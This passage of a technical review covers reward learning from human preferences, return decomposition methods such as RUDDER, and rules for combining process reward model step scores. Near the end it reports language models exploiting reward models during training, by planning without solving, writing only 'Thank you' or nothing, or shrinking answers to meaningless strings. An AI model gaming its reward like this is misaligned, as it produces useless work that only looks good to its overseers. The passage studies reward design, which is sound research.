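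A separate demonstration gives clearer evidence that memory helps. A one-legged robot learned to do a double backflip in a single jump with a reward from the Preference Transformer, trained on 300 human comparisons, but not with a reward from a Markovian model. The reward has to reflect how many times the robot has already turned over, which its current posture doesn't show. Adding a count of rotations to the state might have let the Markovian model succeed too.

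### A better-tuned baseline

The original Markovian model may have been poorly trained. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, trained a re-tuned version on the same human labels for the eight hopping, walking and robot-arm tasks. Their reported scores average about 84 for the re-tuned Markovian model, 79 for the Preference Transformer and 68 for the original Markovian model.

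They credit the improvement to careful tuning and data augmentation. On one task, they show that training the reward model for too few or too many steps produced worse agents. To augment the data, they took matching stretches from the two clips in a comparison, such as 64 of their 100 steps, and reused the original label. About four-fifths of the improvement came from the two hopping tasks, where average scores rose from 12 to 70 and from 58 to 103.

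This comparison has the opposite bias. Hejna and Sadigh copied the transformer's scores from the earlier work instead of retuning it, and they say that their augmentation can't be used with history-based models. The tasks also didn't include AntMaze, where the transformer had its largest lead. Their results show that lack of memory was not the only cause of the first baseline's poor performance, but they don't show that Markovian models are better.

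Their main contribution was a method that fits the agent's estimates of long-term value directly to the human choices, without a separate reward model. It also assumes a sum of Markovian rewards. It too averaged about 79 on the eight tasks, with less than a tenth as many parameters as the Preference Transformer.

### Labels from a crowd

In *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) collected comparisons from about 100 paid workers with no experience of reinforcement learning or robotics. The workers read a description of each task and studied five examples explained by experts. The researchers checked their accuracy against a small set of expert answers and discarded labels that fell below a threshold.

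Yuan and colleagues trained a Markovian model and a version of the Preference Transformer on these labels, then trained agents with three algorithms: IQL, Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) and TD3BC. They repeated this with scripted labels based on the benchmark's rewards. The table shows the transformer's lead in points with human labels, with its lead with scripted labels in brackets. A negative number means the Markovian model did better.

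| Algorithm | AntMaze | Running, hopping and walking | Robot hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 0.2 (−1.2) | −4.2 (−3.8) | 4.8 (1.9) |
| CQL | 13.1 (16.3) | 5.5 (1.2) | 2.0 (−0.8) |
| TD3BC | 1.7 (−6.8) | 19.9 (−11.5) | 3.8 (2.8) |

With human labels, the transformer led in eight of the nine cases, compared with four for scripted labels. In seven cases its lead was larger with human labels. This is better evidence than the original AntMaze result that human choices contain something a Markovian model misses, because the scripted labels show how the transformer performs when preferences are additive. The evidence is still weak, because each score averages only three training runs and human labels are also noisier than scripted ones, which could affect the two networks differently.

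The results also undermine the original AntMaze comparison. On the four mazes that Kim and colleagues used, with the same learning algorithm, Yuan and colleagues' Markovian model averaged 51.7 and their transformer 51.1. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the Markovian model had averaged 20.2. Yuan and colleagues used different labels and combined three reward networks in their Markovian model, so it is unclear which change eliminated the difference between the two models.

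*PrefMoE* used the same crowdsourced labels for locomotion and AntMaze, and trained every reward model it compared on the same fixed set of human choices. Its model is a transformer with four "experts", separate parts that can specialise in different ways of judging a clip. This model had the highest average score in each of three groups of tasks, but no method was best on every task. The Markovian model fell short on recordings of robots that were still learning. The paper attributes this to bursts of fast movement that can look good in a single step even though they lead to a fall.

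That explanation would also fit a viewer who adds up the value of each moment. The fall could lower the total, and the burst could be bad only because of the risk it creates. The new model also allows for disagreement between raters, so its lead over the Markovian model can't be attributed to history alone.

### Rewards that depend on the future

A later event can also change how someone judges an earlier one. Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, let each reward depend on the next k steps of the clip:

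score = Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ | steps t to t + k)

The future is unknown when an agent acts, so the method then averages each reward over the futures that could follow. It uses many unlabelled trajectories to estimate how likely each future is.

They illustrate the benefit with a gamble that leads to a good outcome 10% of the time and a bad one 90%. The safe alternative always earns 0, which is better than the gamble's average. The training data has four comparisons. In two of them, a winning gamble beats the safe choice. In another, a winning gamble beats a losing one, and in the last, the safe choice beats a losing gamble.

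A Markovian model credits a win partly to the decision to gamble and partly to the good outcome. The first two comparisons raise the reward for gambling and lower the reward for playing safe, while only one comparison does the reverse. The comparison between a win and a loss doesn't affect the reward for gambling, because both clips contain it. Training on this data therefore tends to make the model overrate the gamble, even though gambles usually lose.

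In all 500 training runs, both models predicted all four choices correctly. But the Markovian model gave gambling a higher reward than playing safe in almost half of the runs, while hindsight preference learning consistently favoured playing safe. Gao and colleagues note that the agent might still learn to play safe from the Markovian rewards, since it would also receive the rewards for the outcomes. The choices in this example came from true returns, so hindsight helped here by dividing credit better, not by fitting a non-additive preference.

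They also ran experiments with human labels. On four hopping and walking tasks, hindsight preference learning averaged 90, compared with 81 for their version of the Preference Transformer and 78 for their Markovian model. On a task where a robot hand twirls a pen, the three scored 71, 11 and 14 respectively. Imitating the clips that people preferred scored 36 on the pen task, so the Preference Transformer and the Markovian model both did worse than using no reward model. Hindsight preference learning also learns from the unlabelled trajectories before it fits any choices, which may account for part of its lead.

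Gao and colleagues warn that details such as how the researchers rescale the learned rewards can have a large effect. Scores on a single hopping task show how much results vary between groups, even though all of them used IQL:

| Source | Labels | Markovian | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Researchers | 11.6 | 84.5 |
| Hejna and Sadigh | Same as above | 70.2 | Not trained again |
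| Gao and colleagues | Same as above | 64.3 | 77.4 |
| Yuan and colleagues | Crowd workers | 87.1 | 22.7 |

The Markovian model's score varied by almost 60 points with the same labels. That is far more than the difference between the two types of model in most of these studies, so a single comparison is weak evidence of which type describes people better.

### Predicting choices and training agents

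The main results in these studies are the scores of trained agents, which are only indirect evidence of how well a reward model predicts people's choices. The gambling example shows that two models can predict the same choices but give an agent different rewards.

A reward model can also predict people perfectly and still be of little use to the agent. Suppose a model has learned the exact rewards in the coffee example, including how they depend on whether a cup is in place. The agent can't detect the cup and has to use the same probabilities at both steps. Its best policy is to place a cup with probability 5/6 and pour with probability 1/6, which earns an average of 0.42 points. An agent that knew whether a cup was in place could earn 10.

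Most of the history-based models in these comparisons had this mismatch. Kim and colleagues' agents chose actions from the current state alone, although their rewards depended on earlier steps. Hejna and Sadigh criticise this as theoretically inconsistent. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues also gave the agent the previous step's predicted reward. The average score fell from 49 to 38 in AntMaze and from 84 to 77 in hopping and walking. They think the scores fell because the learning algorithm's settings had been chosen for agents without memory. One number may also be too little to convey the relevant history.

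The scores measure how much of the benchmark's reward an agent collects, and that reward is a sum of step rewards that a designer wrote. Kim and colleagues found that their own choices often disagreed with those of the script based on these rewards. For example, the script preferred a robot that was closer to the goal even though it had flipped over. An agent could therefore lose points for doing what the raters wanted. The researchers also watched pairs of trajectories from agents trained with different reward models, without knowing which was which, and favoured the Preference Transformer's agents. This comparison measures what people want better than the benchmark does, but the judges were the same researchers who had provided the labels.

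### What a controlled test would hold fixed

A fair test would use one network and change only what each reward can depend on. Researchers could train a transformer normally, then train it again with attention to other steps blocked, so that each reward depends only on the current step. Both versions would have the same size, labels and tuning effort, and any data augmentation would have to suit both. A model can weight moments unequally without using history in its rewards, or use history while weighting them equally, so the test would also need to run each version with and without unequal weighting, for a total of four versions.

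*PrefMoE* includes a control of this kind, but uses it to measure what the extra experts contribute. With one expert instead of four, the model becomes identical to an earlier transformer model. The Markovian baseline differs from both models in many ways.

Each version should then predict human choices that it did not train on, preferably between clips from new trajectories. The cross-entropy loss on these choices would measure accuracy without involving an agent. Researchers could repeat the test with artificial additive preferences that are as noisy as the human ones. If history improved predictions only for the human labels, the size or flexibility of the network would be unlikely to explain the improvement.

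The state also has to contain everything relevant about the present. If it records a robot's position but not its speed, a network with memory can infer the speed from earlier positions and predict choices better, even if people judged each moment separately. Regret doesn't create the same problem when the state is complete, because a Markovian model can predict regret-based choices by learning optimal advantages.

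Finally, earlier events in the clips need to be able to affect people's choices. Three-second clips chosen at random may rarely meet this condition, and both versions could then predict equally well whether or not people's preferences depend on history. It would be better to test independence directly by offering people the same pair of endings after different beginnings. Raters could also explain their choices. *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) already collects reasons along with comparisons of clips that share a start, a goal and a set of obstacles, although its model still combines rewards predicted for each step. If a rater chose a clip because the robot checked the doorway before going through it, researchers could use that reason to identify the two steps whose order mattered, then build a new pair of clips to test whether that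 order affects choices.

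## How can one judgement of a whole be divided among its steps?

Return decomposition turns a single score for a whole trajectory into rewards for its steps. Researchers developed it for tasks where the environment gives one score at the end, and most evidence about it comes from such tasks.

### Why a late score slows learning

An agent using temporal-difference learning estimates how much return to expect after each action by moving each step's estimate toward the next step's. Suppose a task has fifty steps and always ends with a score of 10, and each update closes a tenth of the gap. After the first episode, the last step's estimate is 1 and the others are still 0. After the second, the second-to-last step's estimate is 0.1. The first step's estimate doesn't change until the fiftieth episode. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the number of updates needed to correct such estimates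 grows exponentially with the delay.

Monte Carlo learning instead averages the complete returns that followed each action, but those returns also include the effects of everything else that happened. Suppose an early choice changes the return by 1 point, and fifty later steps each add or subtract a point at random. The agent would have to try each option about 400 times to measure the difference with a standard error of half a point. If the choice had its own noise-free reward, one try of each would be enough.

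A single score is less of a handicap when the learner knows it is a sum of Markovian rewards, because the learner can then combine information from many trajectories. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* that splitting each episode into more segments and reporting the sum for each one does little to speed up learning. Splitting helps much more when the agent receives only a thumbs up or thumbs down for each segment, with the probability of a thumbs up given by the logistic function of the segment's sum. Raising the sum for a whole episode from 8 to 9 increases the chance of a thumbs up from 99.97% to 99.99%, which is almost impossible to detect, while raising the sum for a single segment from 2 to 3 increases it from 88% to 95%.

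How well an agent can learn from final scores also depends on how it gets its data. According to *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025), a learner with recorded trajectories that cover the relevant states and actions well can convert totals into step rewards with a moderate loss of accuracy. But *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) constructs two-step tasks in which an agent that has to explore needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the number of unknown reward parameters if it sees only final scores, but roughly with the square of that number if it sees step rewards.

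### Paying out changes in a prediction

RUDDER trains an LSTM to predict the final return G from every beginning of a trajectory. Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, writes the objective for a trajectory of n steps as

(Ĝ(all n steps) − G)² + λ × average over t of (Ĝ(first t steps) − G)²

where Ĝ is the prediction and λ sets how much the early predictions count. The reward for step t is the change in the prediction:

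rₜ = Ĝ(first t steps) − Ĝ(first t−1 steps)

In the coffee example, suppose the robot places a cup (P) or pours coffee (C) with equal probability at each step. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average value of all trajectories that begin with the same actions. That average is −1.25 before the first action, rises to 5 after P, and reaches 10 if C follows.

| Trajectory | Prediction after first action | Prediction after second action | Reward for first action | Reward for second action |
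|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 5 | 10 | 6.25 | 5 |
| PP | 5 | 0 | 6.25 | −5 |
| CP | −7.5 | −5 | −6.25 | 2.5 |
| CC | −7.5 | −10 | −6.25 | −2.5 |

The robot earns 6.25 as soon as it places the cup, because good coffee is now possible. The reward for the second action averages 0, whatever the first action was. The robot can therefore learn how good the first action is by averaging its immediate reward and ignoring later rewards. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if the expected future reward is zero after every step.

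RUDDER doesn't require the score to be a sum of Markovian rewards, because the LSTM's memory lets each reward depend on the history. But memory also creates a problem. If the last image shows a full cup of coffee, the network can predict the score from that image and give the earlier steps no credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the network the change in state at each step.

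### Equal shares and fitted shares

The simplest method gives every step the same share. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, write this uniform redistribution as

r(s, a) = average of G/n over the recorded trajectories that contain action a in state s

A step that often appears in good trajectories ends up with a high reward, but the method can penalise a good action for the mistakes that tend to follow it. Suppose a robot can carry all the cups on a tray, which scores 10 if it walks slowly and −30 if it runs, or carry them one at a time, which always scores 4. If half the recorded tray trips involved running, picking up the tray gets a reward of −5 (half the average of 10 and −30) and walking slowly gets 5 (half of 10). These add up to 0, compared with 4 for carrying the cups one at a time, so the robot avoids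 the tray even though carrying it slowly would score 10.

Least-squares decomposition looks for step rewards whose sum is close to the score. It minimises the average of

[G − (r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(sₙ, aₙ))]²

This method assumes that the score is a sum of Markovian rewards. When the rewards in the coffee example could depend only on the action, the best-fitting rewards led the robot to place two cups. But if the state includes whether a cup is in place, exactly one set of rewards fits all four values.

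Most tasks have far more steps than scores, so many different sets of rewards fit the scores equally well, and Ren and colleagues call the problem ill-posed. Chen and colleagues show that an agent that first fits the rewards and then uses them to decide where to explore can get stuck in places where it never collects the data that would correct the fit.

Least squares is also expensive for long trajectories, because the learner has to process every step to use a single score. Randomised return decomposition, which Ren and colleagues introduced, uses K random steps at a time and scales up their sum:

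[G − (n/K) × (sum of r over the K steps)]²

For example, if 64 steps out of 1,000 have rewards that add up to 30, the estimate for the whole trajectory is 30 × 1,000/64, or about 469. Ren and colleagues prove that, on average, this objective equals the least-squares objective plus a penalty for uneven rewards:

n² × (variance of the rewards within the trajectory) × (1/K) × (1 − (K − 1)/(n − 1))

With K = 1, the penalty has its full weight and the solution is uniform redistribution. With K = n, the penalty vanishes, leaving ordinary least squares. With K = 64 and n = 1,000, the penalty has about 1.5% of its full weight, enough to favour smooth rewards among the many that fit. The rewards are still Markovian, and the method still sums them.

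### Cutting a trajectory in two

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, train a recurrent network S to score parts of trajectories. They cut each trajectory after a random number of steps c and minimise

[S(first c steps) + S(remaining steps) − G]²

A second network then learns a Markovian reward for each step by predicting the difference

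S(first t steps) − S(first t−1 steps)

Since many histories can lead to the same state, this reward is an average over them.

Lin and colleagues point out that the score of a part can be any function of its steps and need not be a sum, although their proofs assume that the total is a sum. However, the total must be a sum of Markovian rewards if the two parts' scores add up to it wherever the cut is made, and if any history that reaches a state can precede any future that starts there. Moving the cut one step later moves that step from the second part to the first, so the first part's score must gain exactly what the second part's score loses. The gain can't depend on what comes later and the loss can't depend on what came before, so both can depend only on the step itself and its position.

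In the coffee example, a network that reads only actions therefore can't fit both PC and CP.

### When the best policy stays the same

Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that a redistribution keeps the same best policies if the new rewards add up to the original score on every trajectory, because every policy then has the same expected return as before. This holds even if the credit is divided poorly, though a poor division can slow learning.

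The rewards in the table for the coffee example add up to 1.25 more than the person's values, because the prediction started at −1.25. This doesn't affect the choice of policy, because the extra amount is the same for all four trajectories. But errors in the network's final prediction vary between trajectories, so RUDDER adds a last reward equal to the part of the score it has not yet assigned.

The proof assumes no discounting. With discounting, an earlier reward counts for more, so moving rewards can change which policy is best. Redistribution also doesn't help an agent that can't detect the relevant history.

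Uniform redistribution doesn't preserve the totals, as in the example of the robot with the tray, and least squares preserves them only if the fit is exact. Lin and colleagues use a weaker condition, that the estimated value of every action in a state is wrong by the same amount, which leaves the best action unchanged. Their method meets this condition when the scores of the two parts add up to the total wherever the trajectory is cut.

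### From Atari games to language models

In its original experiments, RUDDER did best where delays were long. In one task, only the first two of twenty moves mattered. The right pair of moves lost 50 points immediately but gained 150 at the end, while any other pair gained 50 immediately. RUDDER learned this far faster than the standard methods. Across 52 Atari games, it learned faster than a standard algorithm in 32 and had a higher final score in 29. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warned that it might not help when rewards come promptly, because training the LSTM takes extra time.

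Ren and colleagues later compared several methods on simulated walking and running tasks in which the learner received only the total reward, after up to 1,000 steps. Over 30 runs per task, randomised decomposition generally learned faster and found better policies than RUDDER or uniform redistribution. Removing the penalty for uneven rewards made randomised decomposition perform worse on most tasks. Lin and colleagues reported further improvements with their method. The totals in these experiments were sums of the simulator's own rewards, so the additive methods' assumption was correct.

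Many newer methods keep that assumption. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (2025) allows rewards at neighbouring steps to be correlated, but still treats the return as approximately their sum. *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025) uses a transformer that ignores the order of steps in an episode by default, but recommends giving the network each step's position if the reward depends on history.

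Researchers now use RUDDER mainly as a baseline and a source of ideas. In October 2026, Selvakumar tested it on a task in which an agent decides whether to repair a watch and finds out 50 steps later whether the decision was a good one. Over 20 runs, RUDDER took an average of 3,327 episodes to learn the task, while a method that first tests which parts of the state the agent's actions control took 1,532. That test is practical only when the agent observes only a few state variables, as in this task.

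Researchers are also studying this problem in language models. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes dividing credit as the shared bottleneck in training models to reason and to act as agents. GRPO, a common training method, gives every token in an answer an equal share of the final score. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) adapts RUDDER by giving more credit to the parts of an answer that make a known correct solution more likely. On four of five mathematics tests, the resulting model did better than one trained with GRPO, but training took 1.5 to 2 times as much computation.

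Giving each step its own credit does not always help. *SeekJudge* (2026) added a score for each step to the reward for a whole computer task. For one model, the success rate on new tasks rose by 1.5 points in one application and fell by 1.7 and 10 points in two other settings.

### Dividing credit for a human choice

A person who compares two clips doesn't give either one a total score that could be divided among its steps. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, instead divide the return that the reward model predicts. They note that many reward functions can explain the same choices, and assume that the steps that mattered to the viewer are those that best summarise the clip.

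To find those steps, they train a transformer to predict what happens next in the environment. The attention it pays to each step gives an importance score αₜ. Multiplying this score by the clip's predicted return gives a target for the step's reward, and training minimises

(error in predicting people's choices) + λ × average over t of (rₜ − αₜ × predicted return)²

If a clip has a predicted return of 10 and its three steps have importance scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the targets are 5, 3 and 2. The importance scores affect only this second term. The predicted choice still depends on an unweighted sum of Markovian rewards, so the preference model is still additive.

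Agents trained this way earned on average 20% more reward on simulated robot-arm tasks than agents trained with earlier methods, and 15% more on another set of control tasks. The choices came from the tasks' hand-written rewards, not from people, so these results show that the method can divide credit usefully, but not that it identifies what people attend to.

There are reasons to doubt that it does. The importance scores are never negative, so every target in a clip has the same sign as the clip's predicted return. If the robot drops a cup during a clip that is good overall, the method pushes up the reward for dropping it, most strongly if the drop helps to predict what happens next. Ielanskyi and colleagues draw a related distinction for language models between what contributed to a trajectory and what contributed to its reward. Attention in a network that predicts the environment can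 reveal only what contributed to the trajectory, because the network is never trained on which clip the person chose.

### Scores that are not plain sums

Tang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards*, drop the assumption that a delayed score is a sum. Their model weights and adds history-dependent rewards much as the Preference Transformer does, but it learns from numerical scores instead of comparisons. They tested it on simulated control tasks in which the agent received a score every 5 to 500 steps. A program calculated the scores from the simulator's hidden rewards in three ways:

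- SumSquare adds up |rₜ| × rₜ, which makes large rewards count for more.
- SquareSum adds up the rewards and multiplies the total by its own absolute value.
- Max multiplies the number of steps by a weighted average of the rewards, in which a reward r has a weight proportional to e³ʳ, so the highest rewards dominate.

SumSquare, SquareSum and Max differ in how far they depart from additivity. SumSquare is still a sum of Markovian terms, because each term depends on one step. SquareSum isn't a sum, but it ranks individual sequences in the same order as the ordinary total. Only Max can reverse the preference between two versions of a step depending on the other steps. Two steps with rewards of 0 and 0 score 0, and raising the second reward to 2 increases the score to 3.99. But if the first reward is 3, the same change lowers the score from 6.00 to 5.91, because it shifts weight from the better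 step to the worse one.

Methods that assume equally weighted sums did much worse with these scores, and Tang and colleagues' model outperformed them in most environments. When the scores were ordinary sums, the model did about as well as the best of these methods, and its weights stayed close to 1. With Max, its weights peaked at the steps with the highest hidden rewards. The researchers chose the scoring rules themselves, so the experiments show that a flexible model can learn such rules, but they don't show which rule a person uses.

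*Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Delayed Rewards* (2021) requires only that earlier steps not change the ranking of possible continuations. The scores for sharpening a knife and chopping vegetables meet this condition even though they are not sums. The method estimates the value of whole sequences, so it doesn't need to divide the score among steps. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, however, it worked well only when delays were short.

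### Why a share is not a value

A score doesn't determine how to divide it. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) trains a conversational agent with rewards of the form

r′ₜ = rₜ + Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁

where Φ, the potential, rates how well the conversation is going. Since Φ is 0 before the first turn and after the last one, these additions cancel over the whole conversation. Any other potential that starts and ends at 0 would leave the total unchanged too, while giving different turns the credit.

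In the coffee example, each division below accounts for PC's 10 points. The starting amount is what the learner predicts before the robot acts.

| Division | Starting amount | Placing the cup | Pouring the coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half to each step | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Least squares, if the state records the cup | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| RUDDER, if the robot acts at random | −1.25 | 6.25 | 5 |
| RUDDER, if the robot takes the better action 90% of the time | 7.55 | 1.45 | 1 |
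| RUDDER, if the robot always takes the better action | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The last three rows use the same method and preferences and differ only in the robot's behaviour. RUDDER rewards a step for improving on what the learner expected, and an action that a skilled robot almost always takes barely improves on that expectation. When the robot always takes the better action, the shares become optimal advantages, so making the coffee correctly earns nothing, even though the person wants the coffee just as much.

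The first cup earns its 6.25 points because the robot might pour coffee into it. If the robot places another cup instead, it loses 5 points, and the person values two cups without coffee at 0. The 6.25 points therefore don't show that the person values a cup by itself. If a designer gave the same 6.25 points per cup to a robot that has cups but no coffee, it would fill the table with cups, although nothing in the original judgements suggests that anyone wants them there. To find out whether the person values a cup alone, the designer could tell them that no coffee will follow and ask them to compare a robot that places one cup and stops with one that does nothing.

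## Can a long answer be scored by adding up its steps?

Reward models for chatbots usually score a whole answer at once. The network reads a prompt and an answer, and its output at the last token is the answer's score. Fitting these scores to people's comparisons doesn't require assuming that an answer's score is the sum of scores for its steps, because the score can depend on the full text in any way the network can represent.

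The network also outputs a number at every earlier token, but standard training ignores those numbers, and they mean little. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) used them to predict which of two answers was better from the first half of each. With standard reward models, the predictions were correct 48% to 60% of the time, depending on the network, while chance would give 50%.

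Whether scores can be added matters when someone wants to score parts of an answer, such as its sentences or the steps of a proof. A process reward model scores each step, often by estimating the probability that the step is correct. The score can depend on everything written up to that point, because the text so far serves as the state. But the step scores don't necessarily add up to the value of the whole answer, so whoever uses them has to decide how to combine them.

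### Combining the steps of a proof

How step scores are combined matters in best-of-N selection, where a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. Suppose the reward model must choose among three proofs of the same theorem. Proof A has ten steps. Nine score 0.95, but the fourth contains a fatal error and scores 0.05. Proof B has ten sound steps that are harder to follow and score 0.85 each. Proof C has only four steps, all sound, which also score 0.85 each.

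| Rule | A (ten steps, one fatal error) | B (ten sound steps) | C (four sound steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 8.60 | 8.50 | 3.40 |
| Average | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Geometric mean | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Product | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Minimum | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

A fatal error makes proof A invalid, yet A ranks first by sum, average and last step. It ranks last by minimum, by a wide margin. The sum and the product also depend on length. B has a larger sum than C only because it is longer, and a smaller product only because it has more factors below 1. The geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n scores, removes this effect of length.

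For proofs of equal length, averaging the step scores gives the same ranking as adding them. Multiplying the scores gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms. No rescaling can turn the minimum into a sum, because the minimum violates preferential independence. Raising one step from 0.4 to 0.8 improves a proof whose other steps all score 0.9, but makes no difference if another step scores 0.1. The last-step rule ignores the earlier scores, but the last score can itself reflect everything before it, so the rule comes close to scoring the whole answer.

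### Which rule picks better answers?

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that the right way to combine step scores depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones are, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. But many process reward models learn from Monte Carlo estimates. A language model completes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's label depends on how many of those attempts reach the right answer. Such a score already estimates the chance that the whole solution will succeed. If the estimate is 50% at each of ten steps, the product is about 0.1%, even though the solution still has a 50% chance. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend using the last score for these models.

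Their measurements only partly support this. They had a language model write eight answers to each question in seven benchmarks, mostly in mathematics. The table shows the percentage of chosen answers that were correct for four reward models of about the same size.

| Reward model's training labels | Last step | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels for steps | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
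| Monte Carlo (trained by Zhang and colleagues) | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Monte Carlo (the original Math-Shepherd model) | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| Monte Carlo, filtered by a language-model judge | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 |

Scoring an answer by its last step worked best for one of the two plain Monte Carlo models but worst for the other. With the first model, this advantage disappeared when a larger language model wrote the answers (69.3 for the last step, 69.5 for the product and 69.4 for the minimum). Choosing the most common of the eight answers, without a reward model, gave 66.2, which beat three of the four reward models under every rule.

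Other comparisons also found small differences. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) reports average accuracies of 47.45% for the mean, 47.34% for the minimum, 47.01% for the product and 45.88% for the best single step. The researchers still chose the minimum, reasoning that one error invalidates a proof. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), the last step and the product scored within a point of each other for all three language models tested. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which used questions from 14 subjects, including law and history, found that the minimum did better than the mean or the last step. *Grounding the Score* (2026) compared five rules on problems with images and found the geometric mean best or nearly best.

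Papers still differ in how they combine step scores into a score for the whole answer. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product for reward models that classify steps as right or wrong and the minimum for those that give other kinds of score, while *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses the last step's score. *SCAN* (2025) found more benefit in adding up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer and choosing the answer with the highest total.

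Two rules for combining step scores can have similar accuracy on final answers yet often select different solutions. Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, applied the product and the geometric mean to the same step scores for 32 solutions per problem. With one reward model, the solution selected by the product had the correct answer on 372 of 500 competition problems, and the one selected by the geometric mean on 369. The two selections differed on 216 problems, and on 149 of those both had the correct answer.

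Zheng also deleted a step from one solution, scored the shortened version and added it to the candidates. Deleting a step removes a factor below 1, which tends to raise the product. For example, removing one step from proof B raises its product from 0.20 to 0.23, even if the argument no longer follows without that step. Across seven reward models and two benchmarks, the deletion changed the selected candidate more often with the product than with the geometric mean, by 9.6 percentage points on average. For the reward model in the previous paragraph, the difference was only one or two points and could have been due to chance.

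A correct final answer also doesn't guarantee good reasoning. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), 66 of 996 correct answers had very low reasoning scores. Zhang and colleagues found that such cases become more common as problems get harder, and that most process reward models miss them. For four of the models they examined, the lowest step score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. Since that step usually contains the answer, scoring a solution by its lowest step score often meant judging only the answer.

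### Training on a sum

A poor scoring rule does limited damage when it is only used to choose among finished answers. It can do more in training, where the language model learns to write whatever scores higher. Reinforcement learning normally credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. If every step scores 0.85, a ten-step answer totals 8.5 and a twenty-step answer totals 17, so training rewards padding. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, points out that a few high-scoring steps can also make up for wrong ones.

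Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, give an example from their training runs. A language model planned how to rotate a complex number, then made mistakes in the calculation. Positive credit makes a step more likely in future, and negative credit less likely.

| Step | Score | Summed credit | Minimum-based credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
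| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 (solving) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 (solving, first error) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 (solving) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 (solving) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 (solving) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 (solving) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

Summed credit makes all the planning steps more likely and all the solving steps less likely, so the language model learns to plan and never solve anything. Minimum-based credit makes every step less likely, with the largest drop at the first error.

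In its pure form, minimum-based credit gives the worst step's score to that step and every step before it, and 0 to the steps after it. Here, steps 1 to 7 would each receive −0.70. Cheng and colleagues use a softer version, in which they multiply each score rᵢ by the weight

exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

and then add up the results from each step onward as usual. The lower the temperature T, the more weight goes to the worst step. The table uses T = 1, and the training runs used 0.1. The algorithm still adds up rewards, but each reward now depends on the whole answer, including what comes later.

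The base model in their main experiment averaged 39.5% on five mathematics benchmarks. With summed credit, training collapsed after 25 steps, and the average had fallen to around 30% by step 80. Minimum-based credit raised the average from 39.5% to 49.3%, about as high as training only on whether the final answer was right (48.3%). On one benchmark, it matched that method's accuracy in about 30% as many training steps. Adding known answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3%.

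Minimum-based credit delayed exploitation of the reward model but didn't prevent it. After about 270 training steps without known answers, the language model began to write replies such as "Thank you", or nothing at all. The reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it gave these replies high scores even though no solution followed. Taking the minimum penalizes an answer for a bad step but not for a missing one, because a missing step has no score.

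The rule for combining step scores seems to matter less when the final answer is also rewarded. Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, trained a small language model on competition mathematics. Rewarding only the final answer gave 61.2% accuracy. Adding the average step score to that reward gave 64.0%, and minimum-based credit gave 64.2%.

### Scoring segments and unfinished answers

Many texts don't come in numbered steps. Ding and colleagues cut each answer where the language model was least certain of the next token, which tends to be at words such as "however" or "wait". A process reward model scores each segment from 0 to 1, and every token in the segment gets the same credit:

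(segment score − 0.5)/0.289 + (answer's reward − average reward for the group)

The group consists of several answers to the same question. Suppose half of them are correct. In a correct answer, which gets a reward of 1, a segment scoring 0.7 gets 0.69 + 0.5 = 1.19, and a segment scoring 0.3 gets −0.69 + 0.5 = −0.19. In an incorrect answer, the same segments get 0.69 − 0.5 = 0.19 and −0.69 − 0.5 = −1.19. Without the second term, the answers shrank to short, meaningless strings.

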